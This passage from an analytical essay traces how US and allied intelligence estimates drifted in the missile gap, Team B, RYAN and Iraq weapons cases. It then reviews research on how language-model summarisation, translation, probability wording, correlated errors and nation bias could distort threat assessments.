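In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes of a high-strength aluminium alloy. The tubes could be made into rotors for centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. The CIA concluded that Iraq probably wanted them for this purpose. The Department of Energy, whose laboratories know most about centrifuges, thought Iraq wanted them for an 81-millimetre artillery rocket.

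Unlike Saddam's intentions, the purpose of the tubes could have been settled by measurement. They had exactly the same dimensions as the tubes Iraq already used in its copy of an Italian rocket, and Iraq had told international inspectors in 1996 that it used the same alloy. The Energy Department circulated the dimensions in August 2001. But analysts at the National Ground Intelligence Center, the Army's experts on conventional weapons, judged the tubes a poor choice for rockets without knowing the rocket's dimensions. The CIA took this as expert support for its view that the tubes were for centrifuges. In September 2002, it rejected a suggestion from one of its own officers to get the Italian rocket's specifications, because it had already decided what the tubes were for.

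The tubes would have made usable but inefficient centrifuges. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of these centrifuges to produce enough uranium for one bomb a year. It was seeking enough tubes for at least 100,000, and the Energy Department pointed out that no country trying to acquire a bomb had ever operated that many. An order of that size made much more sense for army rockets than for a secret centrifuge plant.

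*Case Study* includes several other facts that analysts read as signs of a nuclear purpose. They thought Iraq was paying a suspiciously high price, up to $17.50 a tube, but an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 for a less precise one. They thought the tubes were too precisely made for rockets, although Iraq would have had to rework them substantially for centrifuges. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA and the Army's analysts called this a cover story.

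Iraq would have said its aluminum tubes were for rockets even if they were for centrifuges, so its statement was almost worthless as evidence. Analysts could reasonably have ignored it, but they counted it as a sign of deception and therefore as support for their theory. The commission wrote that in some quarters the theory had become one that "literally could not be disproved".

The suspicion had some basis. The Iraq Survey Group found that just before the war Iraq was accepting lower-quality, locally made tubes for the same rockets while still trying to buy precise ones abroad. The group attributed this largely to bureaucratic inefficiency and to engineers' fear of their superiors. Some engineers had asked for tighter specifications just to look as if they were solving a problem.

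### Curveball

An Iraqi chemical engineer seeking asylum, code-named Curveball, told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile plants to evade inspectors. Between January 2000 and September 2001 the Defense HUMINT Service, which handled human sources for the Pentagon, circulated almost 100 reports from him.

The Germans would not let American officers question him. The Pentagon's officers did not try to check his background, because they saw themselves as a "conduit" and thought analysts should decide whether he was credible. The analysts could establish that his story was detailed and technically plausible, but not that he had been where he said. Yet in the 2002 estimate the agencies called him "credible", by which they apparently meant only that his technical descriptions made sense. They also attributed the claim about mobile plants to multiple sources, although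 nearly all the reporting came from him.

Some warnings came early. An American officer who met Curveball in May 2000 thought Curveball had a bad hangover, and noticed that he spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that it believed much of his reporting, but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. Satellite photographs showed a wall across the route he said the trailers took. Analysts set this evidence aside and suggested that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to deceive anyone studying satellite images.

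The most serious warning came at a lunch in the autumn of 2002. According to a CIA division chief, a representative of the German service said that Curveball was "crazy", had had a nervous breakdown and might be inventing his story. At a meeting in December, one of the division's officers argued with the CIA's leading analyst on the case over whether to rely on Curveball. The official who had called the meeting regarded the analyst as the expert on the subject and played down the officer's doubts in his written summary. The commission observed that criticism of Curveball seemed to become milder as officers put it in writing and passed it up the chain of command. The head of the CIA, George Tenet, and his deputy, John McLaughlin, both said that nobody had warned them Curveball might be a fabricator, but the division chief remembered warning both of them.

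On 5 February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell described the mobile plants to the UN Security Council. He and his staff had spent days removing doubtful claims from the speech, but nobody had told him about the doubts over Curveball. After the war, investigators learned that Curveball had lost his job in 1995, the year he said the mobile program began. He had also been out of Iraq during a fatal accident he claimed to have witnessed. The CIA finally questioned him in March 2004 and withdrew his reports that May.

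### A warning that did not reach the report

Analysts thought three other human sources, with one report each, confirmed Curveball's story. One of them had links to the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted to overthrow Saddam. In May 2002 the Defense HUMINT Service issued a notice that this man was a fabricator, but it did not recall his report or attach the notice to it. An analyst who later found the report had to remember the notice and recognise that the report came from the same man, which was not always obvious from the text.

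Analysts were using his information again by July. It appeared in the October estimate and in Powell's speech. A Defense HUMINT Service official who knew about the notice attended both final review meetings for the speech, but didn't realise that it included information from this source.

The CIA later judged that sources linked to the exile group had a "negligible" effect on the estimates as a whole, which is probably right, since Curveball mattered far more. But even a short false report can do serious damage when it appears to confirm another false report. Another of the three sources took back his story in October 2003, and nobody recalled his report either. After the failure, the Defense HUMINT Service adopted the obvious remedy of attaching the warning to the report itself.

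### One source that looked like several

The President's Daily Brief is a set of short intelligence articles that the president receives each morning. The commission read a limited selection of the articles on Iraq and found the same faults as in the other documents, but "magnified". Headlines were sometimes more alarming than the articles. Some articles mentioned several sources when nearly all the information came from one, and others used information from the known fabricator months after the warning about him.

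The daily format also made weak evidence look stronger. When an official asked about an article, the answer often appeared as another article, which other officials also read. One official's questions could therefore produce many articles on a single claim. Readers could easily mistake these for growing evidence when they were seeing the same report again.

Suppose a reader starts with even odds that the mobile plants exist, and each report is three times as likely to appear if they exist as if they don't. Three independent reports should make the reader about 96 percent sure. If all three came from the same man, the reader should be only 75 percent sure, the same as after the first report.

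Analysts often could not tell whether reports came from several sources or from one. *Issues for the US Intelligence Community* (Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues, 2005), a review that former senior intelligence officers wrote for the CIA, found that the agency's reports too often described the same source in different ways. Foreign services also exchanged intelligence without saying who had supplied it. Several governments agreed that Iraq had banned weapons partly because they were reading each other's reports.

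Outsiders have seen little of the Daily Brief itself. The White House refused to show the relevant issues to the Senate Intelligence Committee, so the commission's selection is the main public evidence of what the president read.

### Two dissents

The October 2002 estimate included the views of two agencies that disagreed about the nuclear evidence. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research thought the evidence showed "at most, a limited Iraqi nuclear reconstitution effort", and that the tubes were probably for rockets. The Energy Department also thought the tubes were for rockets, but agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program.

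The Energy Department weakened its own dissent over the tubes by agreeing that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency said they would not have reached that conclusion without the tubes. The Energy Department rejected the tubes as evidence and relied on weaker signs, including reports that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. None of the other agencies gave the uranium reports much weight, and the documents behind them later turned out to be crude forgeries, one of which gave the wrong day of the week for a meeting. The majority agencies therefore agreed on a conclusion while rejecting each other's main reasons for it. A reader who saw only that "most agencies" agreed could not have known that their reasons conflicted.

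An Energy Department analyst told the commission that nobody had put political pressure on the department. He also said that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding. These statements are hard to reconcile unless pressure means only an explicit request.

The drafting process gave no extra weight to expertise. The Energy Department knew more about centrifuges than any other agency, but the National Security Agency and the agency that analyses satellite images both sided with the CIA against it on the tubes. A committee of nuclear specialists that might have examined the dispute did not meet in the weeks before the agencies agreed on the text. A senator had asked for the estimate at short notice, so the agencies had only three weeks to produce it.

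The doubts were also hard to find. Only on page 13 of the 90-page estimate did the agencies admit that they knew less about Iraq's nuclear program than they had before the Gulf War, and by then they had said twice that Iraq was rebuilding it. In remarks quoted in PBS's *Intelligence Failures Background Report*, McLaughlin conceded that publishing the key judgements without enough caveats had been a significant error, and that some readers apparently never saw the full text. The Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* reports that in the public version, the agencies turned qualified judgements into statements of fact and removed dissents. The drafters had written the public and secret versions separately, and dropped phrases such as "we assess" from the secret key judgements when they tried to make the two match.

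Better presentation of the dissents would have helped somewhat, but the main ones concerned the nuclear program and whether Iraqi drones were meant to carry biological weapons. Someone who read every footnote carefully would still have believed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

### Did politicians push the analysts?

The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed any judgement, and every analyst it asked said the same. An official who investigates complaints of politicisation inside the CIA had also reached that conclusion. But he thought the analysts on Iraq had worked under more pressure to produce, and for more senior readers, than any others in the agency's history. The commission had no mandate to examine how policymakers used the intelligence they received.

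The commissioners accepted that the approach of war affected how analysts worked. Analysts knew that American troops might soon face whatever weapons Iraq had, so they leaned towards the worst case. That can be a sensible way to protect soldiers, but they did not tell the estimate's readers they were doing it. Some analysts also said that managers had rewarded judgements that fitted the consensus and discouraged those that did not.

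Paul Pillar was the national intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia, the senior analyst for the region, from 2000 to 2005. He argued in *Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq*, a 2006 *Foreign Affairs* article, that asking analysts whether anyone had pressured them would catch only the crudest kind of politicisation. Few analysts would admit to it, and some might not have noticed it in themselves. They knew well before the war that the administration would welcome some conclusions and ignore others. The officer in Pillar's post had told the commission something similar, speaking of a "zeitgeist", but he also said he did not see how analysts could have reached a different conclusion given the evidence they had.

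The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) treated the jump between the earlier assessments and the October 2002 estimate as a sign, but not proof, of undue influence. The timing supports this for only some of the judgements. The biological estimate began to rise in 2000, before George W. Bush took office, and the CIA's view of the tubes dates from 2001. The chemical estimate changed only in 2002, which is more consistent with undue influence, although the new satellite coverage began in the same year.

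Kerr and colleagues thought policymakers had mostly deferred to the agencies on weapons, where the agencies' secret information and technical analysis seemed to give them special authority. They noted that the same policymakers paid little attention to the agencies' largely accurate warnings about what would happen in Iraq after Saddam. This suggests that officials could influence which intelligence mattered by choosing what to use, without asking anyone to rewrite it.

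All 17 members of the Senate Intelligence Committee approved its 2004 report, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq 'Failures' Condemned*, but they had put off reviewing officials' public statements until a second phase. Jay Rockefeller, the committee's senior Democrat, had complained that its chairman was keeping the use and possible misuse of intelligence out of the inquiry (Congressional Research Service, 2004). More than two years after the first report, *Intelligence Committee Phase II Report* (Rockefeller, 2006) announced the release of two of the five sections the committee had promised.

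Britain's own review, led by Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, reported in July 2004. It also found no deliberate distortion by the analysts. Butler thought they had partly overreacted to their earlier underestimates, so that worst-case judgements risked losing their caveats and becoming the accepted view. The Joint Intelligence Committee had been more careful than the CIA about the tubes and had noted that no definitive intelligence linked them to a nuclear program. But Butler criticised the government's public dossier of September 2002 for not making clear how limited the intelligence was. British analysts made many of the same mistakes under a different government, which suggests that pressure from the White House was not the main cause. However, the two countries were sharing reports, so this is weaker evidence than if the British had reached their conclusions independently.

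## What the four cases share and what corrected them

Drift is easiest to follow in the Iraq case because investigators could compare the wording of a decade of estimates. The other three cases only partly resemble it.

| | Missile gap | Team B | RYAN | Iraqi weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What was unknown | how many ICBMs the Soviets were deploying | what Soviet leaders wanted their forces for | whether American leaders meant to attack | whether Iraq still had banned weapons |
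| What filled the gap | estimates of what Soviet factories could build | Soviet military writings and a theory of Soviet aims | lists of warning signs and a score for the balance of power | Iraq's past behaviour |
| Who benefited | the Air Force, missile contractors, Kennedy's campaign | opponents of détente | the KGB, which set aside 300 posts for the program | advocates of war and Iraqi exiles |
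| How long the error lasted | about four years, 1957–61 | one report; its bomber forecast had failed by 1984 | about ten years, 1981–91 | about twelve years, 1991–2003, with the firmest claims in 2002 |
| Who dissented | Army and Navy intelligence | State Department analysts, in the official estimate | some KGB officers, in private | the State and Energy Departments, on nuclear evidence |
| What ended it | satellite photographs | later counts of Soviet forces | the closure of the program | the invasion and the search that followed |

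Estimators tend to write the most about subjects on which they have little evidence. Steury (1996), a CIA historian who edited a collection of the estimates on the Soviet Union, observed that policymakers demanded the most comprehensive analysis where usable evidence was scarcest. If satellites had photographed every Soviet missile site in 1957, policymakers would not have needed a long paper estimating the number of sites.

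Analysts fill such a gap with an assumption, then use it to decide what counts as evidence. Team B treated the absence of a submarine detector as a possible sign of secret deployment, and the CIA dismissed Iraq's explanation of the tubes as a cover story. The resulting report or estimate then shapes later ones. KGB headquarters praised an alarming report and then received more, and analysts of Iraq's chemical weapons used the high end of one estimate as the low end of the next.

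Almost any estimate of a secretive rival starts with thin evidence and an assumption. It drifts when its conclusions are fed back into later estimates, and the four cases differ most on this point. Team B wrote one report and disbanded, so it shows how the choice of reviewers affects a conclusion better than it shows gradual drift. During the missile gap, the official forecasts were falling for much of the time, while outsiders kept using the old figure. RYAN had a clear feedback loop between headquarters and its officers, but historians dispute whether its reports changed any Soviet leader's mind. Only the Iraq case shows the whole process inside official estimates over many years.

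Robert Jervis, a political scientist whom the CIA hired to study two of its failures, thought deliberate exaggeration was a poor explanation for the Iraq estimates, even though somebody benefited from each alarm. His book *Why Intelligence Fails* (Jervis, 2011) examined those estimates and the agency's belief in 1978 that the Shah of Iran was secure. According to *The Slippery Nature of Secrets*, a Wall Street Journal review of the book, he pointed to the "uniform surprise" of intelligence officers when nobody found weapons in Iraq. Officers who had knowingly distorted their findings should not have been surprised. Their surprise is good evidence against lying, but much weaker evidence against the unnoticed pressure that Pillar described.

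### What ended the errors

The dissenters were often closer to the truth than the majority, but they did not win any of these disputes through written argument. Direct observation, once it was possible, corrected the missile gap estimate and the Iraqi error. A forgotten dispute from 1960 suggests that estimates can also be corrected without such observation.

That January, Khrushchev announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by a third, from 3,624,000 men. The current American estimate was 4,325,000. Allen Dulles ordered a special estimate, and the American military services at first submitted figures that added up to an even higher total. The CIA then pressed them to justify the numbers in detail, and in many cases, Garthoff writes, they could not. The agencies agreed that Khrushchev's figure was "substantially correct". They corrected the estimate mainly by breaking the total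 into parts and asking for the evidence behind each one. It may have helped that the subject was not especially important, so nobody had much to lose by conceding.

Analysts can also get ground truth every year and still not correct their forecasts. From 1974 to 1986, each annual estimate overstated how fast the Soviets would modernise their strategic forces. The forecast for any single weapon could look reasonable, but building all of them would have required an enormous rise in military spending. For example, if ten independent programs each have a 70 percent chance of going ahead on time, the best forecast is that about seven will, and the chance that all ten will is under 3 percent.

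CIA analysts noticed the pattern in 1982 but could not tell which programs to cut from the forecast. By 1986 they had a statistical method for reducing the total. Their office proposed a footnote to explain it, but the estimate appeared without one. Meanwhile, the agencies kept lowering the near-term figures as these proved too high, but generally did not change the long-range projections.

Something similar happened just before the invasion of Iraq. In *The mother of all post-mortems*, a review of Britain's official inquiry into the war, Jervis (2017) asked why neither American nor British intelligence reconsidered its estimates in the last month, when Iraq was finally cooperating with inspectors and they were finding no weapons programs. He had earlier concluded that by the end of 2002 American intelligence officers knew that war was coming whatever they wrote, and "essentially stopped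 doing serious and unbiased work". He thought this might also be true of the British, but warned that plausible explanations are sometimes wrong.

### Errors in the other direction

All four cases involve an exaggerated threat, but they don't show that estimates usually drift towards alarm. In 1974, Albert Wohlstetter documented Soviet missile forecasts that had been too low. According to a rebuttal in The New York Review of Books, the Soviet threat had rarely exceeded the estimators' worst case, and they had usually overestimated it.

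Wohlstetter was right about the ICBM forecasts of the mid-1960s. In 1964 even the Air Force expected no more than 900 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1970, about two-thirds of the number the Soviets deployed. The rebuttal fits the late 1950s and the period after 1974 much better. The errors kept changing direction, so neither side could accurately say "consistently" or "usually" about the whole period.

The errors could even run in both directions at once. In September 1961, when the agencies sharply cut their ICBM estimate, they also raised their forecast for the shorter-range missiles aimed at Europe and Asia. They expected that force to level off at 350 to 450 launchers, up from 250 in the February 1960 estimates. By July 1962 they expected 550 to 650, and the force eventually reached 709. Garthoff traces these low forecasts to the American habit of ranking weapons by whether they could reach the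 United States. Soviet planners ranked weapons differently because they had hostile air bases near their borders.

Errors like these rarely become famous. Garthoff lists 1950s estimates that were too low for Soviet military spending, medium bombers and uranium, and too high for submarines, fighters and aircraft carriers. None became a public issue or significantly influenced national policy. The missile gap, Team B and Iraq are well documented partly because each became tied to an election, a budget or a war, which gave people reason to investigate.

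Errors that understate a threat do attract inquiries when they end in disaster, but historians tend to study them as failures of warning. For example, American leaders anticipated neither the North Korean attack of 1950 nor the Chinese intervention that followed, according to H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for diplomatic historians. In 1962 the American intelligence agencies all agreed that the Soviets would probably not put long-range missiles in Cuba, and U-2 photographs proved them wrong within weeks.

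The Iranian case shows that circular reasoning can lead analysts to underestimate a threat as well as exaggerate it. Because the Shah had not cracked down on the opposition, CIA analysts judged that it did not threaten him. But he could be expected to crack down only if the crisis became very severe, so until then the lack of a crackdown was evidence of almost nothing. The crisis did become very severe, and he still didn't crack down. The CIA had two analysts on Iranian politics and two on the economy. According to the Wall Street Journal, Jervis was also struck by how few people the agency had assigned to the country.

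Analysts who correct one error can easily make the opposite one. American estimates of Soviet missile accuracy were too low in the early 1970s and too high by the end of the decade, and Garthoff suspects that overcompensation was part of the reason. The underestimates of Iraq's programs before 1991 contributed heavily to the overestimates of 2002. An agency that studied only false alarms might therefore become complacent about real threats.

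### The confident estimates of 1984

In May 1984, six months after the Able Archer exercise, the American agencies considered for the first time in a national estimate whether Soviet leaders feared an American attack. They believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict, and they attributed the Soviet talk of war to propaganda. In the same document, they admitted that they had inadequate information about those leaders' thinking. Deep in the text, they also called it "conceivable" that the fear was real. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board quoted both passages in its 1990 report on the episode.

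William Casey, the director of central intelligence, was less sure. In June he sent President Reagan a memorandum from his warning staff, which listed Soviet actions that seemed too expensive to be just for show. The army had stopped helping with the harvest, for example, and some tractor factories had switched to making tanks. But in August the agencies issued a second special estimate that repeated their conclusion in almost the same words. The national intelligence officer for warning thought the draft too categorical. The rules did not let him comment in the estimate itself, so he wrote to its drafter.

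The agencies may have been right that Soviet leaders did not expect an imminent attack, as Miles's archival research suggests. But they had too little information to be so sure, and one of the two possible mistakes would have done far more harm than the other. The Board argued that on questions this grave, analysts should weigh how likely each explanation is and how much harm wrongly rejecting it would do.

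An analyst in 1984 might have thought it 80 percent likely that the war talk was propaganda. If the fear was genuine and the United States ignored it and kept holding provocative exercises, that might have added, say, 1 in 1,000 to the chance of nuclear war. A 20 percent chance of making that mistake would then add 1 in 5,000. The opposite mistake, taking propaganda seriously, might have meant toning down some exercises. A president could agree that the talk was probably propaganda and still sensibly act as if the fear were genuine.

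False alarms can be dangerous too. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, a research note on the Soviet buildup of the 1970s, attributes much of the American military buildup that followed to an exaggerated sense of weakness. But an alarm at least gives people a reason to look harder, as Dulles did when he ordered a search for Soviet missile sites. After a reassuring estimate, people have a reason to stop looking, and the Board found that after 1984 the agencies issued no comprehensive instructions to collect more on the war scare, even as new evidence arrived and analysts disagreed about it.

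The agencies' correction also reached few of the people who had read the mistake. In 1988 they accepted the reports about RYAN in a highly restricted annex to an estimate of Soviet intelligence services. That December, a more widely read estimate of Soviet nuclear forces repeated the old doubts.

### Reasonable inference and bad outcomes

Jervis raised a more basic objection to learning from failures. He argued that bad outcomes do not always result from bad processes, and that fixing the processes will not always prevent them. He considered the agencies' view of Saddam Hussein "very plausible, much more so than the alternatives". Saddam had, after all, hidden weapons before. The Wall Street Journal reports that Jervis did not consider Curveball or the aluminium tubes the root of the problem. He faulted the estimate's certainty more than its content, and doubted that hard questions from policymakers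 would have led the agencies to revise it substantially.

In *Looking Backward and Forward*, written while the search of Iraq was still going on, Wolf made the related point that an unexpected outcome does not by itself prove the earlier estimate wrong. If analysts are right to be 80 percent sure of something, they should still expect to be wrong one time in five. That reasoning is sound, even though the search discredited his other suggestion, that Iraq might have moved or destroyed its weapons at the last moment.

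An inquiry that begins from a known failure will nearly always find faults, since people rarely do anything complicated without making mistakes. Studying failures alone can't show whether those faults made failure more likely. Suppose an agency issues 100 estimates and 20 turn out wrong, and in 18 of those 20 the analysts had relied on an untested assumption about the rival's aims. If analysts had made the same kind of assumption in 72 of the 80 correct estimates, the failure rate would be 20 percent with or without it. As Jervis noted, if Iraq had turned out to have weapons programs, few people would have noticed that the agencies had been too certain or had trusted poor sources.

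A bad process can also have a good outcome. When Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, learned during Able Archer that Soviet air forces had gone on alert, he recommended that American forces not respond in kind. He did not know how anxious Soviet leaders were. The Board called the decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed", and an agency that looked only at results might have wrongly concluded that the process was sound.

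Jervis's argument is a better defence of the starting assumption about Iraq than of what the agencies did with it. The Defense HUMINT Service failed to attach its warning to a fabricator's report, which would have been a fault even if the mobile laboratories had existed. People also began to treat the figure of 500 missiles as a forecast without any new evidence, which would have been a fault even if the figure had proved correct. Checking for drift doesn't require knowing whether an estimate was right. The four cases can show that drift happens and how it works, but not how common it is or what share of wrong estimates it explains.

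Measuring that would require looking just as closely at estimates that turned out well. One candidate is the series issued between October 1954 and March 1957, before the first successful Soviet ICBM test. The analysts knew very little and made assumptions about Soviet engineering, but their forecast came close to the actual date of the first operational missiles. They abandoned it after Sputnik, in a reaction Garthoff calls "somewhat panicked."

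## How language models can shift an estimate without anyone intending it

Researchers can give a language model the same text hundreds of times and count how often it changes the meaning, whereas nobody can rerun the 1957 missile estimate with different analysts to see which mistakes would recur. Since 2025, several teams have run experiments of this kind on medical papers, news stories, exam questions and imaginary crises. None of them used intelligence reports, so applying their results to threat estimates takes some guesswork.

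### Summaries that are slightly too broad

An AI summary that invents nothing can still subtly shift an estimate if its claims are roughly right but a little too general. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific texts they came from. They counted a conclusion as broad if it described people or treatments in general, put a study's past findings in the present tense, or was worded as a recommendation. In one paper, doctors reported that a vein procedure "was safe" in the patients they had studied. DeepSeek's summary called it "a safe and effective treatment option".

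Twenty of the study's 100 medical abstracts contained a broad conclusion. The table shows the number of broad conclusions in each model's summaries of those abstracts, first with a plain request and then with an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
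| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |

Asking for accuracy made most of the models more likely to draw broad conclusions. Across the study it roughly doubled the odds, and only Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Setting the models' temperature, which controls how random their output is, to zero cut the odds by about three-quarters. Peters and Chin-Yee found no significant difference between Claude's summaries and the originals. That slightly understates the problem with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which doubled the number of broad conclusions and only narrowly missed the threshold for significance.

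The study also compared the models with medical specialists, who had written short summaries of 100 full articles for other doctors. The specialists' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. When GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarized the same articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times higher than in the specialists' summaries. An agency's reports officers are probably more like these specialists than like the journalists and press officers who often exaggerate science, so a model would have to meet a demanding standard to match them.

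Suppose an imagery report says that three of the five transporters photographed in March were carrying missiles, and the summary says that the northern transporters carry missiles. The summary contains no invented fact and might well keep a "probably" from elsewhere in the report. Peters and Chin-Yee noted that many of the broadened claims still included words such as "may" and "suggests". A reviewer who checked only for the approved probability terms would therefore miss the change. Some headlines in the President's Daily Brief on Iraq had a similar fault.

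The newest models in this study were from March 2025, and developers have released several generations since, so its percentages are a poor guide to a model an agency might use now. Newer models in the sample tended to be worse than older ones, though ChatGPT-4.5 was better than ChatGPT-4o. Greater general ability had evidently not fixed the problem by then, and it would be unwise to assume it has since.

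*Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) examined what happened to hedges when models shortened the transcripts of Japanese medical videos on YouTube. The shortened transcripts tended to lose the hesitant phrases people use in speech. Formal expressions of uncertainty became more common, but the increase was smaller than the loss of conversational ones. This matters for intelligence gathered from people, who mostly give it in speech. A model's summary might turn the railway clerk who "thinks his colleague maybe said" something into a source who "indicated a possible" delivery, which sounds more careful but conveys less of his doubt.

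### Text that passes through several models

An agency that uses AI to translate, summarise and draft may run the same report through several models in a row. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) had models translate short English texts into another language and back 100 times, and measured how much of each version the original still supported. In one news story, a lorry driver was fined after his load of slabs fell and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. After two translations into Thai and back, the car was only damaged and was worth "up to" £50,000. After ten, a bus had been fined $50,000. After 100, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation.

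The damage depended heavily on the languages and models used. Translating through French with one model did little harm over 100 rounds. When each round went through French, Thai, Chinese and German and used two models, the original supported only about 5 percent of the text after ten rounds. Adding a second model did not reliably help. In French, two models together gave worse results than either alone, while in Thai their results fell between those of the stronger and the weaker model.

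The experiment used very small models, with seven to nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), and no agency would translate a report 100 times. Its more useful findings are about what reduced the damage. With the temperature close to zero, the text lost a little accuracy in the first two rounds of translation through French and then stayed stable. Detailed instructions also helped, which seems to conflict with the result for medical summaries. But a translator can follow an instruction to leave nothing out, whereas someone writing a summary has to leave things out and needs to know which omissions matter.

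The errors in the lorry story also had no consistent direction. "Up to £50,000" is more cautious than the original, and the bus is simply wrong. Random errors like these make an estimate less reliable without pushing it towards alarm or complacency. The broadened medical summaries are a better model for drift because their errors mostly went in the same direction.

### What "unlikely" means to a model

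Even if a hedge survives, a model may take it to mean something different from what the analyst meant, as ordinary readers do. A survey by Fagen-Ulmschneider, reproduced in *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022), asked people what percentages they attached to such words. Their median for "likely" was 70 percent, within the range that ICD 203 sets for US analysts. Their median for "unlikely" was 20 percent, at the bottom of the official range of 20 to 45 percent. For "improbable", which the directive treats as a synonym of "unlikely", it was 10 percent. An analyst who correctly writes "improbable" for a 40 percent chance of attack will therefore lead many readers to think an attack is much less likely than the analyst does.

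People use some other words even more loosely. "Possible" can mean anything from 17 to 89 percent, according to research described in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025). People also read the same phrase as a higher probability when the event is common or its consequences are severe.

Models learn these words from text that people wrote, so they probably don't follow the directive by default. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which models converted probability words into numbers much as people do, but their numbers depended substantially more than people's on how plausible they rated the statement itself. If this carries over to intelligence, a model could give "unlikely" a higher number in a sentence about a Russian attack than in one about a French attack, even if both analysts meant 25 percent. It might then choose a stronger word in its summary of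 the Russian report. The model's starting assumption would have changed the evidence, much as the CIA's assumption about the aluminium tubes changed how it read Iraq's explanation.

That chain of steps is a conjecture, but an agency could easily test it by changing the country's name in a few hundred old judgements and asking a model to summarise each version. Agencies can also tell a model to use the directive's table, which is easier than persuading the analysts Kent called "poets" to use it.

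### When several models agree

An analyst who distrusts one model might ask another, which is sensible as long as the two make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested that assumption on hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. They counted how often two models picked the same wrong answer, out of the questions both got wrong.

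In a set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong options, they would have agreed 33 percent of the time. In a set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42 percent, against about 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Kim and colleagues report that another team, using a different measure, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

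The comparison with chance exaggerates the problem somewhat. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would also agree on them more often than chance would predict, and the study did not test people on the same questions. Analysts can share an error without using software, as they did in 1960, when every American agency overestimated the Soviet missile force. It would be more useful to compare the agreement between two models with the agreement between two analysts who trained at the same agency and read the same reports.

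Still, shared errors can greatly reduce the value of a second opinion. Suppose two models are each right 80 percent of the time on questions with four possible answers. If their mistakes are independent, an answer they agree on has about a 2 percent chance of being wrong. Now suppose that when one is wrong, the other is also wrong half the time, and that they then pick the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, as in the smaller set. The chance that an agreed answer is wrong rises to about 8 percent. That is still better than the 20 percent for either model alone, but an analyst who assumed independence, the mistake that made Curveball look like several sources, would underestimate the risk of error by a factor of four.

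The study's results on automated checking are more worrying for agencies that plan to have AI review drafts. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. The marking model gave too much credit to less accurate models, because it marked their mistakes as correct when it had made the same ones. It gave too little credit to more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong when its own were mistaken. An AI reviewer might similarly approve errors it shares with the drafting model and object to an analyst who has noticed them. Such a reviewer would have objected to the dissents by Army and Navy intelligence in August 1960.

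Unlike exam questions, estimates rarely have answers that someone can look up. The study came closest to testing judgement when it had 20 models rate how well job applicants fitted job descriptions. The models' ratings differed from a person's in similar ways, but this is harder to interpret because, if the person had misjudged an applicant, all the models would have appeared to make the same error.

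### Leanings about particular countries

Shared errors matter most when they concern the rival an agency is writing about. *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (Choi, Choi and Jang, 2026) tested for such errors in four fairly small models, GPT-4o-mini, Llama, Mistral and Qwen. It used 722 records from the UN Security Council and covered the Council's five permanent members. In one test, the models had to choose which of two members was more "uncooperative" or "irresponsible" in carrying out each of the Council's eight functions. All four models, including the Chinese model Qwen, ranked China worse than its voting record implied on six of the eight functions.

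That result depends on how the researchers turned votes into a standard. They gave a country credit for voting in favour of drafts that later failed and subtracted more for voting against them, with some adjustments. On this measure, China ranks first on human rights among the five members. A model that ranks China lower may be using relevant information that the votes leave out.

In a second test, the models voted as each country on 66 failed drafts. This test had a firmer standard because their answers could be compared with the real votes. A positive score meant that a model had made the country more supportive than it really was, and turning a "no" into a "yes" added a full point. The United States, Britain and France scored between 13 and 25 with every model. China and Russia scored minus 30 with GPT-4o-mini, which made them much more obstructive than they had been. With the other three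 models, they scored between minus 5 and plus 9, which is fairly close to balance, though errors in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

So the most consistent mistake was describing the Western countries too favorably. This could still distort a threat estimate, because estimates often compare two sides. A model that describes Russia accurately but the United States too favorably could produce a milder version of the mismatch behind the missile gap.

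In another test, the researchers took resolutions that the Council had adopted, falsely told each model that they had been vetoed, and asked who had vetoed each one. Three of the four models blamed Russia far more than anyone else, naming it between 351 and 584 times in roughly 650 cases. Choi and colleagues write that all four models did so, but GPT-4o-mini named the United States 394 times and Russia 240.

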